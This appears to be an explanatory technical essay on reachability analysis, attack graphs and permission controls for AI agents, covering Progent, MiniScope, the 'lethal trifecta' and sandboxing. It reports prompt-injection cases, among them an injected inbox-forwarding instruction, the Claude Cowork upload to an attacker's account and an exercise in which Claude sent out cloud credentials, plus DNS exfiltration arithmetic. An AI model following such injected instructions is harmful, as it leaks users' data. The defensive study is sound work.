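Cloud networks suit reachability analysis because their whole configuration is already in one provider's records. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*, by Backes, Bayless and colleagues, describes Tiros, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) built to analyse its customers' networks. Tiros combines a snapshot of a customer's network with a set of logical rules describing how AWS networking behaves, over 240 of them in one version. A general-purpose solver then determines, for example, which machines are reachable from the public internet over SSH, a protocol for remote login.

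One of the rules computes transitive reach. Machine *a* can tunnel to machine *b* if *a* can contact *b* directly over SSH or can tunnel to some machine *c* that can tunnel to *b*. The solver applies the rule repeatedly until it produces no new results, much as breadth-first search does.

Backes and colleagues timed two solvers on 10,000 randomly selected snapshots from December 2018. MonoSAT had a median time of 1.39 seconds and a worst case of 2.6 seconds, while Soufflé had a median of 5.1 seconds and a worst case of 45.1 seconds. Neither solver was consistently better on larger artificial networks. MonoSAT usually solved networks of 100,000 machines, which Soufflé never did, but it needed almost an hour for one network of 10,000 machines that Soufflé solved in 81 seconds. MonoSAT was slow there because the network had a vast number of distinct paths and it had to examine each one separately.

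Reachability can also be computed for a network before anyone builds it. Bridgewater Associates, a hedge fund, worked with AWS on a Tiros-based system that checks new designs before deployment and proves that they contain no network path for smuggling data out. The proof applies to the network as modelled, and it can't rule out someone leaking data through a destination that the design permits.

AWS's Reachability Analyzer, a troubleshooting service, uses the same model, according to *Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths*. It ignores whether the machines behind a load balancer are working, and AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works* states that the service does not support domain lists in AWS's network firewall. Many operators limit an agent to a list of domain names, and those who rely mainly on that list have to check it some other way, for instance by trying forbidden connections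 from the agent's own machine.

### Attack graphs

Network analysis covers the route and, in part, the open service. It doesn't show what an intruder gains by exploiting a flaw in that service. Attack graphs add this by including software flaws, accounts and permissions among the facts. MulVAL, a tool by Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005), in *MulVAL*, derives them with logical rules. In simplified form, one such rule might be:

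an attacker can run code on *B* if the attacker controls *A*, **and** *A* can contact a service on *B*, **and** the service has a remotely exploitable flaw.

The "and"s mean that an intruder must meet every condition, whereas in the invoice agent's graph any single arrow was enough to continue. The secrets store gives an intruder the password for the payment system, but the password is useless without a route there, which the simple graph assumed existed. If the only route starts from the support agent's machine, the intruder has to get through both uncertain links. If the links are independent, the chance of success falls from 5% to 0.3 × 0.05 = 1.5%. An attack graph represents this correctly because each rule's conclusion requires all of that rule's conditions. If several rules lead to the same conclusion, any one of them is enough.

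Once the facts are collected, the analysis takes seconds for networks with thousands of machines. Ou and colleagues tested MulVAL on a real network with hundreds of users, where it found that software flaws allowed a breach of the security policy, and the administrators took measures to fix it. The tool could reason about 84% of the Red Hat Linux bugs in OVAL, a standard format for describing vulnerabilities. It could not account for the other 16% or for undiscovered flaws.

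An engineer can allow for unknown flaws by adding hypothetical ones to the attack graph. Adding one to the ledger's server shows what an intruder could reach if that server turned out to be vulnerable. If the engineer adds one to every service, the graph becomes close to a plain map of routes again. Assuming that every service has a flaw is safer if attackers find new flaws quickly, but it produces far more paths than anyone can close, so somebody has to choose which ones to cut.

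### Heat-ray and chains of stolen logins

An intruder may not need software flaws to move between machines. When a user logs in to a computer on a typical company network, the computer keeps a ticket that lets it act for that user elsewhere. An intruder who controls the computer can use the ticket on every machine where the user has administrator rights, then collect the tickets of whoever has logged in there, and repeat. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) call this an identity snowball attack in *Heat-ray*.

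They drew a graph of one large organisation, using data from eight and a half days in March 2007. It had 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 security groups, joined by about 4.5 million arrows of four types:

- from a machine to each account that logged in there
- from an account to each group it belonged to
- from an account to each machine it administered
- from a group to each machine that its members administered

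Dunagan and colleagues randomly chose 1,000 machines on which someone had logged in and computed how many others an intruder could take over from each. From 981 of them, the intruder could take over more than 1,000. This assumes that people keep logging in to the same machines, so an intruder who waits will eventually get every ticket. They also tried assumptions that favour the defender, in which each ticket disappears immediately after the login and no login recurs. An intruder who started from the median machine could still take over more than 700 others within a day.

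Administrators can't remove 4.5 million arrows, and many are necessary for work. Heat-ray looks for a small set of arrows whose removal would split the graph into large separate parts, a problem called sparsest cut. An exact solution would take too long, so the software samples 1,000 starting points, finds shortest paths from them, and counts how many paths include each arrow. Arrows on many paths are good candidates for removal.

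An administrator then accepts or rejects each proposal. Heat-ray uses these decisions to estimate how costly other removals would be, and proposes a new list. The accepted changes fell into three groups:

- removing administrator rights from very large groups
- changing automated scripts that left powerful tickets on every machine they visited
- restricting powerful accounts to a few secure computers

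The scripts were a serious problem because the easiest way to update many machines is to log in to each one with an account that administers them all, which lets an intruder on any one of them take over the rest. A safer script creates a temporary local account on each machine, uses it to do the work, and then deletes it. Dunagan and colleagues converted an existing script this way with fewer than 20 lines of new code.

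After one round, the number of dangerous starting machines fell from 981 to 453. Dunagan and colleagues attribute this drop to removing administrator rights from groups with thousands of members, and they approved only nine such removals in that round. After ten rounds the number was 41, 96% fewer than at the start. The software made 9,000 proposals in total, of which 1,745 were acceptable, and the process took less than three hours.

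Simpler methods did much worse than Heat-ray. Listing the 3,000 largest groups, the most obvious method, was almost useless because only 2.4% of them had administrator rights anywhere. The table compares Heat-ray with rules of thumb that worked better than listing the largest groups.

| Method | Starting machines, out of 1,000, that lead to over 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| No changes | 981 |
| Restrict the accounts with the most logins and administrator rights | over 776 |
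| Remove rights from groups with the most members and machines | over 503 |
| Both of these rules | over 240 |
| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |

The second rule removed the rights of 167 groups, more than the 160 that Heat-ray identified, and still left more than half of the starting machines dangerous. The rule is weak because it treats each group in isolation, whereas the damage depends on where the group is in the whole graph.

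These figures come from removing arrows in a model of a single organisation. Dunagan and colleagues judged most proposals by guidelines they had developed with the organisation's administrators, and the 96% doesn't measure how many changes would have interrupted somebody's work. The 41 remaining machines may also be hard to eliminate, because accounts with important administrative duties have to log in to some machine.

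### When the rights themselves can change

Every method so far shows only what a system can reach at one moment. If the system can also create accounts, grant roles or start other agents, these methods don't show which rights it could acquire. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) traces the formal version of this question to Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, who showed in 1976 that it is hard to answer for unrestricted systems.

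One model of access rights uses a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over the resource. Commands change the table, for example by letting a file's owner give someone else the right to read it, or by letting a program create a new program. The question is whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right in a cell that lacks it.

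No algorithm can answer this question for every possible set of commands. The table can grow without limit, and the commands can be chosen so that the table imitates any computer program, with the right appearing only if that program halts. An algorithm that answered the access question would therefore determine whether an arbitrary program halts, which Alan Turing had proved no algorithm can do.

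The result means that an organisation with sufficiently flexible rules for changing rights can't rely on a tool to give an exact answer, though it doesn't make every real system unpredictable. Mark Miller's topological bound still works as a safe overestimate if the engineer also assumes that every conditional step succeeds, that nobody ever revokes a right, and that whatever a system creates is part of that system. The graph is then finite, and breadth-first search works again. For example, if the invoice agent may edit an access policy, it gets an arrow to everything the policy could ever permit.

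The alternative is to restrict the rules. In the take-grant model, from the same decade, programs can change rights in only four ways:

- *Take*: if *X* has the take right over *Y*, *X* can copy any right that *Y* has.
- *Grant*: if *X* has the grant right over *Y*, *X* can give *Y* any right that *X* has.
- *Create*: *X* can create a new object and hold any rights over it.
- *Remove*: *X* can give up a right.

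If these are the only rules, an algorithm can determine, in time proportional to the size of the graph, whether *X* could ever get a given right over *Z*.

The model also shows that a one-way arrow may not limit much. Suppose *X* has the take right over *Y*, *X* can read a file *Z*, and *Y* has no rights over either of them. *Y* can still end up reading *Z*:

1. *Y* creates an object *V* and holds the take and grant rights over it.
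2. *X* takes from *Y* the grant right over *V*.
3. *X* grants *V* the right to read *Z*.
4. *Y* takes that right from *V*.

This works only if *X* and *Y* cooperate. An administrator might reasonably assume that ordinary programs won't, but two AI agents may cooperate without either operator intending it, because one agent's output can contain text that leads the other to do its part.

### Parisel's graph of influence between agents

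Parisel applies graph analysis to groups of agents. Each point in his graph is an agent, and an arc from agent *U* to agent *V* must meet two requirements.

*U* must be able to write to a resource that *V* can read, or the two agents must be able to send each other messages. An arc through a shared resource runs from the writer to the reader. Parisel treats every message channel as two-way, even when one agent only delegates tasks to the other, because the returned results may contain a prompt injection.

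The meeting must also have enough potential impact. Parisel arranges the company's resources in a tree, with divisions that contain departments and departments that contain teams. The distance between two actions *a* and *b* on different resources is

*d*(*a*, *b*) = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1),

where *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources and *F* is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. In his example, two resources in the same finance team have *D* = 3, which gives *F*/128. One in finance and one in engineering have only the operations division in common, so *D* = 1 and the distance is *F*/8. For a shared resource, the influence potential Φ(*U* → *V*) is the largest distance between anything *U* can write and anything *V* can read. For a message channel, it is the largest distance between any action of one agent and any action of the other.

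The arc appears if Φ(*U* → *V*) is at least θ, a threshold the company's security staff choose. In the example, one agent can write to an interest-rate feed in finance, another can read a signing key in engineering, and the two share a queue. The potential is 1.75/8 = 0.21875. Parisel sets θ to the same number, so the arc appears. Another pair of agents also has a working connection, but both relevant resources are in one finance team. Their potential is 1.75/128, or about 0.014, which is below θ, so the graph omits the arc.

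A higher threshold θ shortens the list to review by omitting connections that exist. An upper bound on reach requires setting θ to zero, which keeps every meeting. The result also depends on whether a potential equal to θ counts. Parisel's formal definition requires a potential of at least θ, but an earlier passage counts only potentials greater than θ as high impact. Three of the four arcs in his example equal θ exactly, so the stricter reading would remove them.

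Once the arcs are in place, an agent's "effective autonomy" is its own permitted actions plus those of every agent it can reach. The search is computationally feasible, since the worst case for 100 agents with 50 permitted actions each is about 25 million pairs of actions.

The model also checks for combinations of permissions that reviewing each one separately would miss. In one of Parisel's cases, an agent that requests access to a document writes the evidence that a second agent reads before deciding whether to grant access. Both agents stay within their individual limits, but the approval doesn't protect the document because the first agent can influence the second's decision.

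This method ranks configurations for review. As Parisel acknowledges, an arc does not show that data flows between two agents, that one can command the other, or that an attack has happened. The model does not represent time or the order of steps, and it treats reading a record and deleting it as equally distant from everything else. Parisel tested it only on the invented example, so nobody knows yet how many of the flagged configurations would be dangerous in a real company.

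Using agents as the only points in the graph has another drawback. Parisel's model would include the invoice agent's path through the ticket system if θ were low enough. But it would miss the path from the ledger to the secrets store, which has the larger expected loss, because no second agent is involved and nobody listed the forgotten key among the invoice agent's permissions.

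## Deciding what a system needs to reach

A map of what a system can reach usually includes far more than the system needs. Someone has to decide which connections to keep and put them on an allowlist. They can base this decision on what the system's maker declares, what the system's traffic shows, or what its current task requires.

### What the maker declares

A networked light bulb needs to contact the service through which its owner's phone controls it, and almost nothing else. The bulb's maker knows this, but the person who installs it usually doesn't. Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD) is an internet standard, RFC 8520, for passing that knowledge to the network. Lear, Droms and Romascanu (2019), in *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification*, set out how it works:

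1. The device sends the network a web address, called its MUD URL. It can include the URL in its request for a network address, carry it in a certificate, or announce it to the switch it connects to.
2. The switch or router forwards the URL to a MUD manager, a program on the local network.
3. The manager fetches a file from the maker's web server over an encrypted connection, and checks the file's signature.
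4. The file lists the communications the device needs. It names outside services by domain name and local machines by class, such as "same-manufacturer" or "my-controller".
5. The manager turns the names and classes into addresses on this particular network, and configures the switch or router to enforce the resulting rules.
6. If the maker changes the file, the manager updates the rules. When the device disconnects, the switch can delete them.

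The classes are necessary because a maker can't know the addresses in a customer's building. In one of the standard's examples, anyone may print on a printer, but only local machines may open its management page. If the printer's address is 10.0.5.20, the manager might produce these rules:

| Entry in the file | Rule on the switch |
|---|---|
| Allow printing | Any address may contact 10.0.5.20 on ports 631 and 515 |
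| Allow local web access | Addresses from 10.0.5.0 to 10.0.5.255 may contact 10.0.5.20 on port 80 |
| Deny everything else | Drop all other traffic to or from 10.0.5.20, except replies |

Lear and colleagues call the file's contents "not directives, but suggestions", and leave the final decision to the network's administrator. They concede that makers have no reason to publish a file unless networks refuse devices that lack one. MUD mainly protects the device from other machines. How well it protects other machines from a compromised device depends on how the network receives the file's URL. An intruder who controls the device could send the URL of a more permissive file, though a URL inside a certificate is harder to replace.

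The standard excludes general-purpose computers because their makers can't foresee how people will use them. The makers of an AI agent can't foresee all its connections either, since these depend on what each user asks for.

*Clear as MUD* (2018) presents a tool that turns a recording of a device's traffic into a MUD profile, and a method for checking the profile against an organisation's policy before anyone installs the device. The tool produced profiles for 28 consumer devices. *Verifying and Monitoring IoTs Network Behavior using MUD Profiles* (2019), by Hamza, Ranathunga and colleagues, also covers 28 devices and shows how an operator can identify a device by its profile and notice when its behaviour changes. The profiles in both papers come from recorded traffic, so they describe what the devices did during the recording, which may differ from what their makers intended.

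### What the traffic shows

An operator can let a system run for a few weeks, log every connection, and permit only those. This needs no help from the system's maker, but it misses rare connections. If a system makes a connection once every 90 days, a 30-day recording that starts on a random day will miss it two times out of three. If there are five such connections on unrelated schedules, the chance of recording all five is (1/3)^5, or 0.4%. Events without a schedule can take even longer to record. If a database fails over to its standby at random, once every 90 days on average, the operator has to record for about 270 days to have a 95% chance of seeing a failover.

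Rare connections, such as those used to restore a backup, are often the ones that matter in an emergency. The operator can trigger some of them during the recording, for example by forcing a failover or renewing a certificate early.

The recording also captures anything the system should not have been doing. If an intruder already controls a device, the intruder's server goes onto the allowlist as a normal destination. A longer recording catches more of the connections the system needs only rarely, but it is also more likely to capture abuse. It is safer to start with a freshly reset device on an isolated network, then have someone write a reason next to each destination. Any destination that nobody can justify should come off the list.

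An agent's traffic log combines the needs of many tasks. Suppose an agent summarised confidential reports in March and booked travel on outside websites in April. An allowlist drawn from both months would let it access confidential reports and outside websites in the same session, although no task has required both.

### What the current task requires

Recent official and industry guidance, which is not yet enforceable regulation, favours limits that depend on the task. In its published approach to agent security, Google recommends permissions that change with the current task and the user's intent, instead of a fixed minimum. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority tells developers to limit the tools available to each agent, and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology advises against giving agents administrator rights.

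Deciding what an agent needs to reach involves more than choosing its tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also lists whether the current step needs the tool, which arguments the tool may receive, how much data it returns, and how much authority passes to a sub-agent. Limits on arguments matter most when a legitimate call and an attacker's call use the same tool. For example, a bank transfer to a landlord and one to a thief differ only in recipient and amount.

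**Progent.** Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a system that checks every tool call against rules about tools and their arguments, and blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the rules for each task and revises them as the agent learns more. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in a particular email:

1. The first policy lets the agent search for that email and do nothing else.
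2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes adding the tools for this. Because the change expands the policy, it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model restricts posting to that one recipient. This narrows the policy, so it takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule permits sending email, so Progent blocks the call. If the injection also fools the model into proposing such a rule, that is another expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

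A conventional solver, not the language model, determines whether a policy change expands the set of allowed calls. A new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), where *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows. This partly answers the criticism in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) that hostile text in a tool's results could lead Progent to loosen its own restrictions. Loosening them now requires approval, though a careless approver can still allow it.

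Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks with planted injections. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share was 70.3% without it and 3.9% with it. These runs used GPT-4o and assumed a user who approves every expansion. When a person reviewed the first AgentDojo policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few to check.

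Shi and colleagues report that the agent remained about as useful as before. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) support this with an independent test in *Ajar*. Their agent completed 87.6% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without Progent, and the same share with it when Anthropic's Sonnet 5 wrote the policies. When the smaller Haiku 4.5 wrote them, the agent completed 82.5%. They could not repeat the attack measurement because AgentDojo's standard attack no longer works on their undefended agent. The fall from 39.9% therefore applies to an older model, and Progent may prevent fewer attacks on a current one.

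Sharma and colleagues instead asked which unnecessary calls Progent would allow if an agent proposed them. In one task, a user wants a standing rent payment raised to 1,200, but Progent would also have let the agent set it to 0 or 0.01. Across the benchmark, Progent would have permitted the calls needed for 34 of 609 planted attacks, compared with 99 for a simple list of the right tools for each task.

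**MiniScope.** Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, avoid having a language model write the rules. They start from OAuth, the protocol behind the screens that ask whether an app may read your calendar. OAuth groups a service's functions, called methods, into scopes. MiniScope takes the agent's plan, lists the methods it uses, and finds the least sensitive set of scopes that covers them. In simplified form, it solves

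minimise Σ *c*(*j*) × *x*(*j*), so that every method in the plan belongs to at least one chosen scope,

where *x*(*j*) is 1 if scope *j* is chosen and 0 otherwise, and *c*(*j*) is the scope's cost, which could be the number of methods it opens. Suppose a plan has to read and send mail. A reading scope opens 10 methods, a sending scope 3 and a full-access scope 30. The first two together cost 13, so MiniScope would choose them over full access. It then asks the user to approve them, and keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent.

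A task may have more than one least-privilege scope. For example, a method that finds a colleague's address might belong to both a contacts scope and a calendar scope of equal size, neither of which contains the other. Someone then has to decide whether contacts or calendars are more sensitive. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss such cases.

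Zhu and colleagues also applied their solver to the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. These scopes let it change and delete email, although its interface advertised only reading. MiniScope added 1–6% to the time a task took. The evaluation measured permissions, delay and user effort, but not attack success or task completion, so it can't be compared with Progent's on those measures. MiniScope's limits are coarser than Progent's. A scope for sending Slack messages typically covers everyone in the workspace, so MiniScope would not stop an agent with that scope from messaging the wrong person.

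### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

A reviewer who approves connections one at a time can approve several that are dangerous together. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison used the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. A prompt injection can make an agent with all three collect the private data and send it out. If any of the three is missing, this theft fails.

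Suppose an injection has a 5% chance of succeeding in a year and the data is worth $1 million. The expected loss from the trifecta is then $50,000 a year. Removing any one of its three parts would avoid that whole loss, even though the part added last appears to cause it. The operator should therefore remove the part that contributes least to the agent's work.

Meta turned the idea into its "Agents Rule of Two", also in 2025. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of these three properties within one session: it processes untrusted input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should have a person or some other reliable check supervising it.

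An email assistant is a difficult case because an inbox is both private and full of strangers' text. An assistant that reads the inbox and sends replies on its own has all three properties, so the rule forbids it from working unsupervised. A designer could try to remove one property in several ways:

| Change | Property removed | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant shows drafts, and the user sends them | Changing or sending | Displaying a draft may load an image from an address that contains stolen text |
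| The assistant reads mail only from colleagues | Untrusted input | A colleague forwards a stranger's message |
| The assistant handles only a public enquiries address | Private data | The mailbox fills with customers' names and complaints |

Drafts are probably the best choice if the mail program doesn't load remote images. The user still has to read each draft before sending it. The enquiries assistant could work if it handled each message in a new session with no access to the others.

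The trifecta describes data theft, so it doesn't cover destruction. An assistant that can delete mail but can't send anything has no outbound channel, yet an injected message could still make it empty the inbox. Meta's rule covers this case because deletion changes something. But it permits an agent that reads public bug reports and can delete a public website, since no private data is involved. Willison raised this objection when Meta published the rule. The rule also lets an agent that reads only trusted text have access to a company's main database, where it can delete records by mistake. Operators therefore need to ask separately whether the task requires each irreversible action.

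Two agents may each satisfy the rule but break it together if one reads strangers' messages and passes its notes to another that holds private data and can send email. Systems that limit one agent's tool calls at runtime don't check for this, so Parisel presents his analysis of groups of agents as a complement to them. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes a list of banned combinations alongside limits based on role and task. This approach fits best with credential control.

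### When access is too narrow

Sharma and colleagues measured how often five defences blocked calls that a task needed and how often they allowed calls it didn't need. They weighted unnecessary calls by harm, so an irreversible payment counted 27 times as much as a harmless read. The table gives their results when Sonnet 5 made or shaped each decision.

| Defence | Unnecessary calls allowed, weighted by harm | Necessary calls allowed | Tasks completed without the defence | Tasks completed with it |
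|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 30.1% | not measured | 92.4% | 89.0% |

Progent and AC4A leave almost the same amount of unnecessary access open, but AC4A blocks more useful work, and the agent's task completion rate is 37 percentage points lower with it. The first four defences can't be ranked by the access they leave open because their margins of error overlap. The benchmark could confirm whether a call was necessary in only 27% of the tests, so Sharma and colleagues had to judge the other 73% themselves.

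A policy that wrongly refuses a small share of calls can stop a much larger share of tasks, because one blocked call may be enough to stop a task. If a policy allows each necessary call with 95% probability, independently of the others, it allows every call in about 77% of five-call tasks and 60% of ten-call tasks.

An agent that is refused access does little damage if it stops and reports the refusal, but can do more if it carries on with partial information. Suppose a company has three warehouses with equal numbers of orders, and its delivery agent can read the databases of only two. If the agent makes 300 lookups a day, about 100 will find nothing. If it then assumes those parcels are lost and refunds $30 for each, the missing permission costs $3,000 a day. The database should return a clear "access denied" so that the agent cannot mistake the refusal for "no such order".

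Coding agents have a similar problem when a first step selects which files they will see. Jarmak notes that a file left out then is unavailable to every later step. A finished result also doesn't prove that the agent had what it needed. In one set of 1,750 runs that Jarmak describes, a model submitted work every time but solved only 44% of the tasks according to an external check, though narrow access was not necessarily the cause. Jarmak therefore checks an agent's capability boundary in both directions, and a configuration passes only if every check does.

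Users who keep running into limits may remove them. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests and found that MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of them, depending on the user's habits, or 90 to 300 times per 500 requests. A simulated user who always chose "Always allow" had to confirm only the first few requests, and after that the agent had every permission it had requested. Asking about each method separately produced about four times as many prompts for one simulated user. Zhu and colleagues chose coarse permissions partly because they expected people to approve many detailed questions without reading them. The simulation involved no real users, so it can't establish how soon people would give up.

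An operator can avoid blanket exceptions by giving each exception a narrow purpose and an end date. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, without counting good performance in one class as evidence for another. For example, six months of sorting mail correctly does not show that an agent can be trusted to delete it.

### Settling a disputed connection

Suppose an agent compares suppliers' invoices with confidential contracts and reports differences to the finance staff. It can't contact anything outside the company. The staff want to give it web access so that it can look up suppliers' registration numbers, but the security team objects. They can settle the dispute with five steps:

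1. **Name the task that fails without the connection, and the person responsible for it.** If nobody can, refuse. Here, staff spend ten hours a month on lookups, which costs $6,000 a year at $50 an hour.
2. **Check the whole set of permissions with the new one added.** The invoices are untrusted and the contracts are private, so web access would complete the trifecta. If it adds a 2% yearly chance of a theft that costs $1 million, the expected loss is $20,000, well above the benefit.
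3. **Look for a narrower connection that does the same work.** A tool could accept one eight-digit number, send it to the official company register, and return the company's name and status. If that reduces the added chance of theft to 0.1%, the expected loss is $1,000.
4. **Grant the narrowest version whose benefit exceeds its expected loss, with an end date.** The lookup tool qualifies. If the worst possible loss would be more than the company could survive, require a person's approval for each use or refuse, whatever the average.
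5. **If nobody can estimate the numbers, consider how a wrong refusal would come to light.** The finance staff would notice a blocked lookup the same day, so the security team can safely refuse first and reconsider when they complain. Nobody would notice a blocked route to a standby database until the main one failed. The team should permit a connection like that in its narrowest form, and test it before anyone needs it.

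## Limiting connections at the network

An allowlist works only if some component refuses the connections that are not on it. Engineers call this outbound control, or egress control, when it applies to connections that a system opens to others. The strictest method for connections that others open to a service is to keep the service unreachable until the caller proves its identity. Both controls remove the network route, the first of the four conditions for reach, so they still work when an agent holds a valid credential or follows a stranger's instructions.

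NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, considers restricting outbound network connections mandatory for coding agents. Without those restrictions, an attacker who injects text into what an agent reads can make it send data to any website or open a remote connection into the machine, without exploiting any other flaw.

### Setting up outbound control

The operator first sets the firewall to block every outbound connection, then adds rules for the permitted ones. Blocking only a list of forbidden destinations would leave too many others reachable. IPv4, the older format for internet addresses, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, so blocking a million known bad ones would leave more than 99.9% reachable, and an attacker can rent a new one within minutes.

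Permitted traffic should then leave through one enforcement point, usually a proxy, which makes connections on behalf of other programs. The operator has to remove every other way out, such as a private link to another office or a forgotten route for IPv6, the newer address format. Otherwise the proxy's rules apply only to the programs that use it.

Name lookup needs its own control, because data can leave through it even when the firewall blocks every ordinary connection. To find a website's address, a machine sends a query to a name server, which forwards it to a server that the domain's owner runs. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive data encoded in the names the machine looks up. If each lookup carries 100 bytes, a list of 10,000 email addresses averaging 25 bytes takes 2,500 lookups, or about four minutes at ten a second. The usual remedy is to let only the proxy look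 up names, and only after it checks them against the allowlist.

The operator should also log refused connections. Once the allowlist is settled, normal work causes few refusals, so a person can read them all. If many runs fail at the same step while trying to reach the same destination, the allowlist probably lacks something the task needs. If one run tries dozens of destinations in a few minutes, the agent or an intruder is probably looking for a way out, and someone should stop the run.

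Telling the agent why a connection failed helps it recover. Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, reports that agents in the code editor Cursor kept retrying blocked commands, but recovered much better once the error message named the limit that had blocked the command.

Connection limits do not stop data from being stolen over a permitted connection. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that after such a theft, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

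### Rules by address, domain name and content

An address-based rule specifies a machine and a port, such as 10.0.5.20 on port 5432. Any firewall can apply it with almost no overhead. It works well inside a company, where a database usually keeps its address and does one job. It is too coarse for the internet, because a content delivery network may serve thousands of unrelated sites from one address. A site's address can also change without notice.

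A rule by domain name can distinguish sites that share an IP address. The program asks the proxy for a host by name, and the proxy can check that name without decrypting the traffic. However, some content networks will deliver an encrypted request to a different site from the one the program named to the proxy, and a proxy that doesn't decrypt the traffic can't detect this. A domain rule also treats all accounts on a site alike.

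Anthropic had this second problem with Claude Cowork, an assistant that works on a user's files from inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The allowlist had to include Anthropic's servers because the product doesn't work without them. An outsider reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved domain.

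Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant" that permits every function the domain offers. It fixed the problem with a proxy inside the virtual machine, which intercepts requests to Anthropic's servers and passes only those that carry the session token issued to that machine. The servers could not have made this check because they cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other client. However, a program with full control of the virtual machine could presumably interfere with the proxy.

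Content rules can be narrower than domain rules. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a proxy for the web version of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When the agent sends code to GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, the proxy attaches the real credential only after checking that the code is going to the branch configured for that session. A domain rule would have let the agent send code to any branch of any project that the credential could change.

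Checking content is harder and riskier than checking names. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic, so every program must trust the proxy's certificate, and programs that accept only the original site's certificate stop working. The proxy also decrypts every password that passes through it, which makes it a valuable target. Someone has to write rules for each service and revise them when the service changes.

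| What the rule checks | What it can distinguish | Cost | Where it is too coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address and port | One machine or service from another | Very little | Many sites share one address |
| Domain name | One site from another at the same address | A proxy, and programs that can use it | The attacker has an account on the permitted site |
| Request content | One account, branch or action from another | Decryption, certificates and rules for each service | A permitted message contains stolen text |

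Even a content rule can't reliably tell whether a support ticket contains part of a confidential contract. Content rules work best when they permit very little content. The company-register tool in the previous section accepts one eight-digit number, which carries at most 27 bits, or about three characters of text. Sending out a 60,000-character contract this way would take roughly 18,000 lookups, and the attacker would also need to see the register's records. For most organisations, address rules are enough inside the company, and domain rules are enough for outside sites where strangers can't hold accounts. Decryption is justified only for outside sites where they can.

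### A limit outside the process

If the check on which sites a program may contact is in the program's own code, anyone who takes control of the program can skip it. The check therefore has to be somewhere the program can't change or avoid. On an ordinary computer, this usually means a sandbox, an environment in which the operating system restricts what a program can do.

Claude Code runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, on the user's own machine. Anthropic's documentation explains what happens when the user has turned the sandbox on:

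1. Claude Code starts the command inside the sandbox. Any program that the command starts is inside it too.
2. On Linux, the command gets a separate network space with no connection to the user's network. On macOS, the operating system by default blocks connections to anything except a proxy.
3. The proxy runs on the same machine, outside the sandbox. Programs find it through standard settings.
4. The proxy compares the requested hostname with the allowlist, which starts empty. What happens to an unlisted host depends on the mode. The user or a second model may decide, and with a strict allowlist the proxy refuses.
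5. The proxy looks up a permitted name and refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses. Otherwise, whoever controls a permitted domain could point it at the user's own machine, or at the local address where cloud machines collect their credentials.
6. If the proxy refuses, Claude Code names the refused host in the command's result.

A program that ignores the proxy settings can't reach the network, because it has no other route. Plain `ssh` and most database drivers ignore these settings, so they can't connect even to permitted hosts. This failure is safe but inconvenient, and it may tempt users to exclude a command from the sandbox, which lets it run with their full access.

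The network limit depends on limits to file access. A command that could edit Claude Code's settings files could make other code run later outside the sandbox, so the sandbox blocks commands from writing to those files. File limits also depend on the network limit, because an agent with open network access can send out any secret it can read.

Before it had a sandbox, Claude Code asked users to approve each potentially risky action. They approved about 93% of requests, and paid less attention the more requests they saw. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced the number of requests by 84%. At Cursor, according to Haugland, sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and a third of requests on supported platforms now run in the sandbox. Both companies are describing their own products, and they measured how often agents were interrupted, not how many attacks the sandbox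 prevented.

In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine work. One step told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's built-in defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have stopped this: outbound controls to block the message, and file limits to keep the credentials out of reach. All 25 attempts used the same prompt, so the 96% success rate can't be generalised to other prompts.

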